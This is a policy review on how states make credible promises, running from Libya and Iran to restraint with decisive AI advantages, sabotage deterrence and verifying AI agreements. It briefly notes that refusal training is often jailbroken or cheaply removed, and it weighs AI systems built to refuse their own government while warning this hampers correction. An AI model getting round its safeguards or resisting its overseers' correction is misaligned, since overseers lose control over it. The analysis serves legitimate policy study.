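
Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, had similar fears. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he took American threats more seriously, but he also expanded his nuclear programme. In late 2001 or early 2002, Libya paid Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network $100 million to $200 million for a uranium enrichment plant. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, Qaddafi worried that the talks he had begun with Washington and London were a trap.

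Pauly describes how the two governments changed his mind. They had already separated their demands. Libya could get UN sanctions suspended by handing over two suspects in the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing, while US sanctions depended on Libya's weapons programmes. They also hid the talks from people who might wreck them, including the Israeli government and John Bolton, a hardline American official. And they showed the Libyans what their intelligence services already knew, so a confession would give away less.

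The promises to Libya were mostly private. William Burns, an American negotiator, told the Libyans in 2001 that Washington had "no interest in regime change", and Britain's prime minister, Tony Blair, later offered a "positive response" if Libya disarmed. Libya asked for a non-aggression pact, but the two governments replied that it had to give up its weapons first. No treaty followed, so the promises had no clear legal force.

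American and British experts made two technical visits to Libya before it announced in December 2003 that it would give up its weapons of mass destruction. They then removed its nuclear equipment, and international inspectors oversaw the declared programmes. These checks missed chemical weapons that Qaddafi had kept hidden, which the new government declared after his fall.

In 2011 Qaddafi's forces moved to crush an uprising, and the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians. American, British and other NATO aircraft attacked his forces for months, and rebels killed him that October. Pauly describes the intervention as reneging on the 2003 bargain. Defenders of the intervention can reply that nobody had promised Qaddafi immunity if he attacked his own population, and that France, which pressed hard for intervention, had not been part of the bargain. Both readings are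 possible because the promise was unwritten. On either reading, a state that gives up weapons has to worry about governments that promised it nothing.

In 2002 Libya had only one small working cascade, a group of nine linked centrifuges, and was far from having a bomb. Its fate therefore doesn't prove that a nuclear programme would have saved Qaddafi, but other governments concluded that it would have. During the bombing in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry called the disarmament of Libya a tactic for invading the country.

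### Iran

Iran nevertheless made a nuclear deal only four years after Qaddafi's death. Pauly finds this hard to explain by threats alone, especially because Iran began serious negotiations after the danger of an Israeli attack seemed to have receded. He credits the Obama administration with repeating some of what had worked in Libya. It negotiated only over the nuclear programme, leaving aside Iran's missiles and foreign policy, and agreed with Iran on which sanctions belonged to which dispute. It also worked out a law that limited how far Congress could interfere with sanctions relief.

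In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years, Iran was to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% (weapons usually need about 90%) and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. The United States and its partners would lift their nuclear-related sanctions, but they did not promise to defend Iran or not to attack it. The State Department described the deal as a set of political commitments, and nobody signed it as a treaty, although the Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231.

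IAEA inspectors had extensive access and reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States withdrew anyway in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) records the Trump administration's objections: the deal restricted the nuclear programme too little and did not cover ballistic missiles or Iran's part in regional conflicts. The new administration thus linked disputes that the previous one had separated. Iran kept complying for about a year, then began to exceed the limits as the sanctions tightened. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September.

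Iran may be the most instructive of these cases for anyone designing assurances, because detection was not the problem. Inspectors had good evidence that Iran was complying, and the United States announced its withdrawal on television. The evidence of compliance did not oblige the United States to stay. The deal might not have lasted even if it had stayed, since the main limits were temporary and Iran might have expanded its programme when they ended.

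### Promises that held

The United States has also made promises that lasted. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly pledged not to invade Cuba, as part of the settlement under which the Soviet Union withdrew its nuclear missiles from the island. Cuba refused to admit inspectors, so Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships for American aircraft to photograph. The pledge held for the rest of the Cold War without a treaty. Breaking it would have risked a confrontation with the Soviet Union, which had its own army to deter an invasion.

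Several states with the skills to build nuclear weapons have also stayed without them for decades, and Knopf's workshop examined three of them:

- South Korea began exploring a weapon after President Nixon said in 1969 that Asian allies should do more for their own defence. It stopped after a combination of American pressure and reassurance.
- Japan relied on its American alliance when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but public aversion to nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki also mattered.
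- Sweden had no alliance. The historian Thomas Jonter searched the archives for a rumoured secret American guarantee and found no evidence of an official one. He thinks informal hints from American officers led the Swedish government to believe that help would come. Sweden also depended on American technology for its civilian nuclear programme.

Alliances probably worked better than general promises because the protector had more at stake. American troops based in South Korea, for example, would be caught up in any attack on it. But a promise to one state can alarm another. Two of the workshop's contributors pointed out that American commitments to defend South Korea make it harder to promise not to attack the North.

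### Which cases people count

The successes are easy to miss because an invasion that doesn't happen rarely makes the news. Knopf also found that states with serious security problems were the most likely to seek assurances and the hardest to convince. Specially negotiated promises therefore tend to go to states already in unusual danger, which biases the record.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 20 states have hostile neighbours and a 30% chance each of being attacked, while 80 safer states each have a 1% chance. If the 20 endangered states obtain assurances that halve their risk, we would expect attacks on three of them (15%) and on about one of the 80 states without assurances (1%). Assurances would look useless or even harmful, although they had prevented three attacks.

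The bias can also run the other way. A state that has little use for nuclear weapons may accept a weak promise and never build any, which makes the promise look effective. Crediting foreign assurances for South Africa's decision to dismantle its finished arsenal would be a similar mistake. Pauly attributes that decision to the white minority government's wish to keep the weapons from the Black-majority government that would succeed it.

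His own evidence is also limited, because he examines four of at least 21 occasions on which states used threats to enforce nuclear restraint, and chose cases in which the two sides were not allies. Detailed histories like these can help explain why a leader gave in, but they can't be used to estimate how often assurances work. Knopf, who studied a different set of cases, concludes that assurances are unlikely to prevent proliferation alone but can help as part of a larger package. He also found that states cared whether others had kept earlier promises and treated them fairly.

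### Experiments on broken promises

Experiments avoid some of these selection problems because researchers randomly assign who reads about a broken promise. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) reports a March 2018 survey of 1,028 American adults, who imagined advising the US government in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and promised peaceful relations in return.

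The researchers varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had respected an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more. On a five-point scale, a record of restraint raised belief in China's promise by about 0.35 points, while Chinese military superiority lowered it by about 0.2. That record did not weaken China's threat, and it made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand.

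Strength still helped China overall, because it made its threat about 0.4 points more believable. This qualifies Pauly's argument, since a stronger state may lose some trust and still get what it wants. The effects were also small compared with the differences between respondents. China's record alone explained only about 2% of the variation in how much they believed its promise.

Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, identifies a weakness in this design. In the scenario where China broke its deal with Vietnam, it had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents might have been reacting to the aggression. Takei therefore kept the behaviour constant. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from that country's earlier commitment to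 peace or military restraint.

Americans judged China, a rival, much more harshly than Japan, an ally, for the same broken commitment. Learning that China had broken the commitment reduced respondents' belief in its future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share who considered themselves likely to believe those commitments fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the falls were 0.16 points and 5 percentage points, and the second was not statistically significant.

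A damaged reputation restrains a government only if it has consequences, and on this point Takei's results are less encouraging. Respondents were not significantly less willing to work with the Chinese or Japanese government after learning of the broken commitment. Across Takei's four other measures of reputation, only three of eight comparisons showed a significant loss, and China lost no more than Japan.

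Voters at home could also punish a leader who breaks a promise of peace, a penalty that political scientists call an audience cost. Takei's experiment didn't test this, and the earlier evidence he reviews is mixed. Two studies found that Americans disapprove of such leaders, but Takei and Phil Paolino failed to replicate one of the studies in 2023. Voters' disapproval would also reassure a foreign government only if that government expected it. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary*, an experiment with 1,404 Americans, found that people can recognise such costs in a rival country, but it concerned leaders who back down from threats.

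All these experiments measure opinions in one country, and none shows that a government will keep a promise in order to protect its reputation. Cebul and colleagues expect officials to react in the same direction as the public, though perhaps more or less strongly. If Takei's difference between rivals and allies also holds elsewhere, a broken promise would do the most damage among states that are already suspicious, which are also the states that most need assurances before they will disarm.

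## Why are promises about powerful AI hard to believe, and what could make them credible?

After the United States left the Iran deal, it still had to work with allies who opposed the decision and deal with rivals who could make trouble elsewhere. A state with sufficiently powerful AI might be able to ignore both. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how such a state could convince its rivals in advance that it would leave them alone.

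In one scenario, the United States leads in AI and gains a decisive strategic advantage from it, a lead so large that it could impose its will on rivals and keep that position. This may never be possible, because the United States would need several difficult technical achievements at once to reduce the damage from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept. But rivals will act on what they believe. If leaders in Beijing or Moscow thought that an American advantage was coming and would end their country's independence, they might attack before it arrived. Knowing that private companies build American AI may not reassure them. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

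Under the restraint that Patell and Guest describe, the United States would still build powerful AI but would promise never to use it to threaten another state's survival. They argue that this promise would mainly serve American interests, because even a war that the United States won would probably be extremely damaging to it.

### What changes when one state pulls ahead

The power-shift problem is that today's penalties for breaking a promise are small compared with what a government could gain by breaking it once it has powerful AI. Sanctions or a ruined reputation can restrain a government that needs trade and allies, but they matter much less to one whose AI has made it far richer and stronger than everyone else. Its good behaviour today is also weak evidence of how it would act then, since it has never had the chance to behave badly at so little risk.

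The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. In game theory, a state's "type" is a characteristic that others can't observe, in this case how much its government would want to exploit a decisive advantage. Standard models of signalling treat the type as fixed, but governments lose elections, replace their officials and change their minds. The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal little more than a year after the president who made it left office. Rivals may also suspect that power will corrupt a government that now means well, and nobody can point to a government that has held this much power and stayed benign.

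A promise therefore has to hold despite both a much larger temptation to break it and a change of government. A penalty that would restrain today's government might not restrain its successor.

### Signals that cost something

A private assurance costs nothing to give, so an aggressive government will give one as readily as a peaceful one. Regular diplomacy still has some value, because repeated contact gives rivals a chance to notice when intentions change. But Patell and Guest put more weight on signals that cost the sender something, and they borrow a classification from the political scientist Kai Quek:

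| Signal | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise reduce the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it avoids the cost | A public vow that would embarrass the government if it broke it |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Money spent on research into making AI models follow published rules |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Funding that research every year |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers some or all of the cost | A deposit that the state forfeits if it attacks |

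An aggressive state can easily imitate a signal that relies on sunk costs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a war would cost either type of leader 60, and that exploiting a decisive advantage would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would pay up to 60 for a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 160, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance of gaining 100. Any price that would deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one, so paying it cannot show a rival that a leader is restrained.

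Installment costs have the same flaw, because an aggressive leader would make the yearly payments in order to be left alone until it was ready.

Tying hands works differently because a state is penalized only if it breaks its promise. In the example, a penalty above 100 would make even an aggressive leader keep the promise, so the rival wouldn't need to know which kind of leader it faced. With a penalty of 30, the aggressive leader would make the same promise and later break it for a net gain of 70.

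The obvious penalty for breaking a promise is public anger at home and abroad, but Patell and Guest doubt that it would be large enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the United States seems to benefit. Foreign governments punish each other through later dealings, which matter little to a state that no longer needs other governments. There would still be some penalty, since a government might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a resentful one. Patell and Guest also cite Takei's survey experiment as evidence that such penalties can make an assurance believable, but its scenario was a military build-up by China or Japan, not a decisive advantage.

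Tying hands would also reveal the leader's type in one situation. An aggressive leader might fear that a rival will catch up if the leader doesn't use its advantage. If it fears this more than an early war, and the penalty for breaking the promise is high enough (at least 160 in the example), it will refuse to make the promise. The refusal would warn the rival, but it would also cause the war the promise was supposed to prevent.

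Reducible costs are more promising because they put something material at stake instead of reputation. A deposit of more than 100 would restrain the aggressive leader in the example without anyone having to be angry. But a deposit that large, and someone able to hold it, would be hard to find.

### Taking the option away

All these signals try to make attacking unattractive but leave the leader free to do it. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make attacking difficult or impossible. The leader might build AI systems that lack abilities such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks, or systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them, even when their own government orders it. Such a guarantee would solve both the power-shift and type-shift problems, since it wouldn't matter how tempted the government was or who was in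 charge.

No one knows how to build such systems reliably. Users regularly get models to do things that their developers trained them to refuse, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo much of that training. The government making the promise would presumably have the weights. Removing the abilities altogether is also difficult, because they tend to emerge as a model becomes more capable in general.

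Even if a foreclosure guarantee worked, rivals would have trouble confirming it. They would need to know that the AI systems they had heard about were safe and that no others existed. Ruling out a secret data centre could require tracking much of the computing power in the United States.

The guarantee would also miss some threats. A model that refuses to design weapons might still help to invent a sensor or a material that engineers then use in a weapon. Extending the guarantee to all such research would give up much of AI's benefit. AI systems also help to build their successors, so each system would have to refuse to create a new one without the same guarantee. Developers would be deliberately making a rule that they couldn't easily change, which would weaken one of the main protections against accidents, the ability to correct a faulty system. Anyone who knew how to make such a rule could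 also lock in something worse than respect for sovereignty.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney mentions a rule under which American models would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a model without that safeguard. He doubts that the United States would constrain itself this much. A weaker rule looks more feasible. AI developers already publish model specifications, which describe how their models should behave, and the United States could have them include respect for other countries' sovereignty. Officials could get around this rule, so it would mostly serve as a signal.

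### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest describe three more mechanisms, which they consider speculative and far outside normal national security policy. They think the United States would be very unlikely to accept any of them today, and they don't claim that it should.

In an escrow arrangement, the leader deposits something valuable with a third party and loses it if the leader breaks its promise. If the deposit is returned on a fixed date, an aggressive leader can wait until then. A better deposit could stay in escrow indefinitely while remaining useful to its owner. For example, the leader could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over a network, while the host country could seize or destroy them after an attack. The leader would then be in much the same position as a middle power that relies on a foreign model.

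The main weakness is the size of the deposit. A deposit worth 5% of the leader's annual income would be worth only 0.5% if AI made its economy ten times larger. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. However, the threat of losing artefacts seems unlikely to deter a government intent on world domination. The leader might also take its property back by force. The host could destroy the chips as soon as an attack began, so the leader would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time.

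Choosing a host would also be difficult, because China might not trust an American ally to destroy American chips, and the United States would not want countries friendly to China to have physical access to them.

An active shield is a weapon with built-in limits on offensive use, an idea that Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler. For example, it might fire only after detecting an enemy attack. The electronic locks that prevent anyone from launching a nuclear weapon without authorisation are a partial precedent, although they restrain individual officers but not the government.

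Such weapons would reassure a rival only if they made up a large enough part of the leader's arsenal, and if the rival could check that nobody had removed the limits or built replacements without them. Checking would be especially difficult for software, since the leader could easily keep an unrestricted copy. The worst problem is deception, because the owner has a reason to trick the shield into detecting an attack that never happened, and an enemy has a reason to hide a real one. Simpler limits are harder to fool. For example, a missile that disables itself in a rival's airspace only has to detect its location, but it couldn't be used to retaliate against that rival.

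Automatic degradation would damage or lock the leader's own assets if the leader attacked first. For example, a device might cut the power to its main military data centres. The closest precedent is the Iran deal, which let any participant report serious non-compliance to the UN Security Council. UN sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no veto could stop the punishment, as one could under the Budapest Memorandum. But those sanctions threatened Iran, whereas an AI agreement would have to apply a similar penalty to the strongest state in the world.

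A false alarm could be disastrous, and a rival would have a strong motive to cause one by forging evidence of an attack. An override would reduce that danger but also let the leader break its promise. The leader might also build new systems without the device, so rivals would still need a way to find secret projects.

### How much reassurance is enough?

None of these mechanisms comes close to a guarantee, but a rival deciding whether to start a war may not need one. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival values being left in peace at 100, being exploited at 0, and striking first at 40, after allowing for the damage and the risk of escalation. If the chance of exploitation is *q*, waiting is worth 100 × (1 − *q*) on average, so the rival waits as long as *q* is below 60%.

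Patell and Guest's model gives the same threshold. The rival refrains from war if the chance of exploitation is no higher than the cost of war divided by the loss from exploitation, which here is 60/100, or 60 percent.

Now suppose that the leader has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and that the rival thinks the leader would be 80% likely to exploit it. The overall risk is 40%, so the rival waits despite its deep distrust of the leader. If the advantage becomes certain, the risk rises to 80% and the rival strikes, unless assurances reduce it to below 60%, a cut of more than a quarter.

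The need for assurances depends heavily on how likely the rival thinks the leader is to gain the advantage. If the rival puts that chance below 60%, it waits even if it is sure the leader would exploit the advantage. At 75%, it strikes unless it thinks the chance of exploitation is below 80%, and at 90%, it strikes unless it thinks that chance is below about 67%. A run of impressive AI results could therefore make an adequate assurance inadequate, even if nobody's intentions had changed.

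This is why Patell and Guest are more hopeful than their discussion of each mechanism might suggest. Real rivals will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one and whether it would use it against them. They may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case a promise has to last only until then. Delaney adds that even a leader certain to defeat China might decide domination wasn't worth it, because it could lose trade, divert resources from its own growth or face a few surviving nuclear warheads.

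But an assurance can prevent a war without making the rival safe. In the example, a rival facing a 40% risk of losing everything waits because striking would be worse. The Budapest Memorandum helped persuade Ukraine to disarm but did not protect it, and an assurance about AI could likewise prevent an attack and then fail to protect the rival.

The value of striking matters as much as the risk. If the rival had a cheap and deniable way to wreck the leader's AI project, striking might be worth 70, and the rival would strike whenever the risk exceeded 30%. Those who favour threats and those who favour assurances disagree mainly about whether this readiness to strike would be dangerous or useful.

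### The case for threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think rivals should be able to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Their concern is superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state came close to building it alone, they argue, other states would see a threat to their survival, whether or not its makers could control it, and would sabotage the project. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to race. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

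A state would start with espionage and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the finished model performs badly. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, missile strikes on data centres, and then broader hostilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They add that the target would struggle to protect itself, because an underground data centre can take three to five times as long to build as a standard one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

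Advocates of deterrence prefer threats because they expect promises to fail. Armed forces want the abilities that a voluntary halt would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (artificial superintelligence) and that American assurances would not reassure Russia. Their main concern is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. They believe this could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

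Patell and Guest object that this dismissal ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. MAIM itself also needs believable promises, because a threat of sabotage gives a state a reason to hold back only if it expects to be left alone when it does. Pauly calls a promise of this kind coercive assurance. If Beijing thought that Washington would sabotage Chinese AI whatever China did, or would race ahead while China waited, it would gain little by stopping. These promises are smaller than a promise about how a state would behave with superintelligence, because a state could break them only by acting in the near future, while its rival could still respond.

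Hendrycks and his co-authors combine threats with cooperation. They want states to spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja think states won't adopt verification without a strong reason and that deterrence would provide one. This is a fair point against proposals that assume rivals will agree to inspections once the technology is ready.

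One critic, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Their intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, since there is no obvious point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia.

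Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They also argue that a threat doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, they note, and no rival has taken down the US power grid to test the limit. They think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, giving rivals time to respond in stages. On their account, sabotage could be useful even if it only slowed a determined rival and made its intentions clear.

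Their reply about the source of the danger is only partly convincing. Rivals would be afraid even without MAIM, but making sabotage easier also makes misjudgement more dangerous. In the example, a mistaken report that raises a rival's estimate of the risk from 20% to 35% is enough to trigger an attack if striking is worth 70, but not if striking is worth 40.

Delaney estimates how likely the threat is to work if the United States leads and China turns to sabotage. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives about a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that the threat works. These are one analyst's judgements,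 and he treats them as largely independent, but they suggest that a policy of sabotage depends on several uncertain steps.

### The case for mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He therefore adds close intelligence on the other side's progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and resilience, which is central to his strategy. Each country would disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, improve its cybersecurity and prepare society to keep working through disruption. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium".

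In the worked example, hardening data centres lowers the value of striking. If that value falls from 40 to 10, the rival waits until the risk of exploitation reaches 90%. Hardening alone protects the leader but leaves the rival more exposed to whatever the leader does next. Mazarr thinks the rival should also be resilient, keep up in AI and retain the ability to retaliate, so that neither side gains a decisive advantage. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, and that MAIM gets this logic backwards by making first strikes part of the plan.

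His strategy relies on AI progress being gradual and uneven. He expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, in some fields well before others, with delays while people test discoveries and build factories. If so, no single moment would offer a chance of world domination or a clear reason to attack. The recent cyber results only partly fit this. The improvement from OpenAI's older model to GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest simulated network wasn't very gradual, but it came in one field and didn't give anyone power over another state.

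Mazarr wants states to conceal and disperse parts of their AI infrastructure to make it more resilient, but this would also make it harder for a rival to check that a state is keeping its promises. Delaney identifies the reverse problem for MAIM, whose supporters might want American developers to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see what they are doing.

Others at RAND have reached a similar position that relies little on promises. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on surviving the AI transition instead of racing to win or trying to limit the pace of AI. It would do this partly by making its AI ecosystem more resilient and partly by countering rivals' new military capabilities. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS,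 makes a broader case for American restraint.

The main obstacle to relying on promises is still the lack of good mechanisms for making them credible. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney considers credible commitments not to misuse superintelligence the biggest way to reduce the risk of a war caused by AI, but also very difficult to achieve. He wonders whether AI might improve lie detection enough to help. Better lie detection might reveal what a leader intends today, but it couldn't reveal what a successor will intend. Patell and Guest also worry that a state able to bind itself convincingly gives its rivals a reason to demand more. A promise to respect their sovereignty seems a reasonable thing to ask for, but they might go on to demand other concessions.

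### Is the race a trust dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that informed and rational states would prefer not to race, whereas both sides of this debate assume that states will be tempted to. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but they conclude that winning the race would still be far worse than mutual restraint. An AI able to defeat the world's armies would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, rivals might go to war to stop the project, and a successful project would give a few people enormous power at home.

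If they are right, the race is a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and cheats only out of fear. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with the following payoffs for one state. (Their table appears to list the two players in an unusual order, and this is the reading that fits their argument.)

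| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. Even quite poor verification could then be good enough. It also wouldn't have to change either state's incentives, since neither wants to cheat on a partner that is complying.

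How much confidence a state needs in its rival depends on how bad it would be to win the race. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50% confident. If it were worth 12, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of confidence would be enough. A government that trusts its engineers and expects no consequences for racing might well value racing alone that highly. Katzke and Futerman consider concentrated power a threat to American democracy, but it might even appeal to a ruler who already wants more control.

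Another example shows how verification could influence a less cautious government. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If Washington considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead despite the risk to humanity. Inspections that reduced the 20% to 5% would give it a reason to stop.

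Katzke and Futerman are more pessimistic than Patell and Guest about commitment. They think no realistic commitment between states could outweigh the stakes when survival is at risk, so they rely on checking that nobody builds superintelligence. Inspectors have a better chance of establishing what a state is doing now than whether it will keep a promise about its future conduct.

They expect the question to be answerable because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres and would look different from ordinary commercial AI. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. They also think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, and they would leave systems that automate cyberwarfare to separate agreements. Those agreements would be harder to verify. The models that broke into AISI's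 simulated networks were general-purpose commercial products, so an inspector looking for a distinct weapons project might not find one.

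## Why are these assurances treated as cybersecurity problems?

Proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements often include computer security measures, such as tamper-resistant hardware, encrypted records and closely guarded data centres. This is because the AI models that states want to limit, and much of the evidence about them, are data stored on machines that one party owns and another distrusts.

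Security engineers usually try to protect three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read data. Integrity means that nobody can secretly alter data or equipment. Availability means that a system works when its users need it. Every party to an AI bargain needs some of these properties, and measures that protect one party can cause problems for another.

### Software, evidence and secrets

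Watching a technician delete a model's weights proves much less than watching a crew cut up a missile, because a copy of the weights may exist elsewhere. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that it is extremely difficult to show that nobody has copied a piece of data. The owner can also alter a model after the inspection, for example by training it to stop refusing requests for cyberattacks, which puts the state relying on the inspection at risk. That state needs integrity, meaning assurance that the model running next month is the one the inspector examined. A digital fingerprint can show that two files match, but it can't rule out other copies.

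Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, expect any software-based military capability to be hard to verify. One of their suggestions is to restrict computing hardware instead. The evidence would then come from chips, logs and sensors in a building owned by the inspected state. Harack and colleagues assume that this state will cheat wherever it can get away with it. The inspecting state therefore needs assurance that no record it relies on has been forged or altered. The inspected state needs the same assurance, because a forged record of a banned training run could lead to sanctions or an attack.

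Monitoring equipment may also reveal secrets to the inspector, so the inspected state and its companies need confidentiality. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out that one cluster of chips may serve scientific research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Someone who measures chip use and network traffic to look for a banned training run could also learn how quickly the state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Even a list of addresses is sensitive, because an enemy could use it to choose targets.

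If someone steals the weights of a model that a supplier sells monitored access to, the supplier can't screen the thief's requests or cut the thief off. States that held back on the understanding that the model wouldn't spread also need the weights to stay secret. Better security removes only part of the risk, because an authorised recipient can still misuse what it receives. Harack and colleagues expect such misuse to remain the main limit on agreements to transfer AI knowledge or resources.

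A state that depends on a foreign model fears that its data will be stolen or its access cut off, so it needs confidentiality for its data and availability for the service. If it buys foreign chips, it also needs integrity, because the supplier might have secretly modified them. The buyer would struggle to detect any changes, since according to Harack and colleagues, techniques that might reveal the whole structure of an advanced chip would destroy it.

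Ordinary computer security mostly helps a trusted owner keep outsiders away. In an AI agreement, the suspect may be the owner, or a supplier with the legal right to switch the service off. Encryption that hides a laboratory's work from a prying inspector could also hide a banned training run.

### How much access is too much?

This conflict between openness and secrecy is much older than AI. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to build fewer weapons, when doing so could often achieve the same result for less money. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but they find this incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. They argue that a state refuses such inspections because the inspectors would also learn things that could help its rival in a war.

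An agreement with inspections therefore needs enough transparency to deter secret cheating. But if inspections reveal too much, the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more transparency than is safe, no level of access satisfies both sides.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement to limit AI training is worth 40 to the inspected state, while cheating is worth 100 if undetected and 0 if detected. The state will cheat unless the chance of detection is at least 60%. If the agreement is worth 50 to the inspecting state, that state will comply only if exploiting what it learns from inspections is worth no more than 50.

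| Access | Chance of detecting a breach | Value to the inspecting state of exploiting what it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 20% | 30 |
| Visits to declared civilian data centres | 45% | 40 |
| Visits to all data centres, including military ones | 70% | 60 |
| Unrestricted access | 95% | 80 |

The inspected state cheats if inspection is limited to satellites or civilian visits, and the inspecting state exploits any greater access. A level of access between the second and third rows of the table doesn't help if the chance of detection and the value of exploitation rise evenly between them, because the value of exploitation reaches 52 by the time the chance of detection reaches 60%.

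Either of two changes would solve this problem. If undetected cheating were worth only 70, a 43% chance of detection would be enough, and visits to civilian data centres would provide it. Alternatively, someone could invent a device that detects 70% of breaches but reveals so little else that exploiting the extra information is worth only 35.

Coe and Vaynman's own model is a repeated game in which the inspected state can also expel the inspectors and start arming openly. An agreement can hold only if the inspected state's gain from doing so, plus the inspecting state's gain from exploiting its access, doesn't exceed the total value the agreement has to divide. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would get no further ahead than it would have without an agreement, so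 neither side would lose anything by signing.

This may be the best argument for the cybersecurity framing, since it suggests that engineers could remove the main obstacle to arms control. However, the model assumes that monitoring can miss a violation but never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman think that a modest rate of false alarms would change little, but that a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain. Records of ordinary computing might well produce a high rate of false alarms.

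Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the years-long construction of such large ships. They failed to limit aircraft. Civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and Britain opposed the inspections that would have revealed a switch because it feared exposing its own weakness, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit without inspections than warships of similar importance, because cyber weapons are neither large nor easy to distinguish from civilian products.

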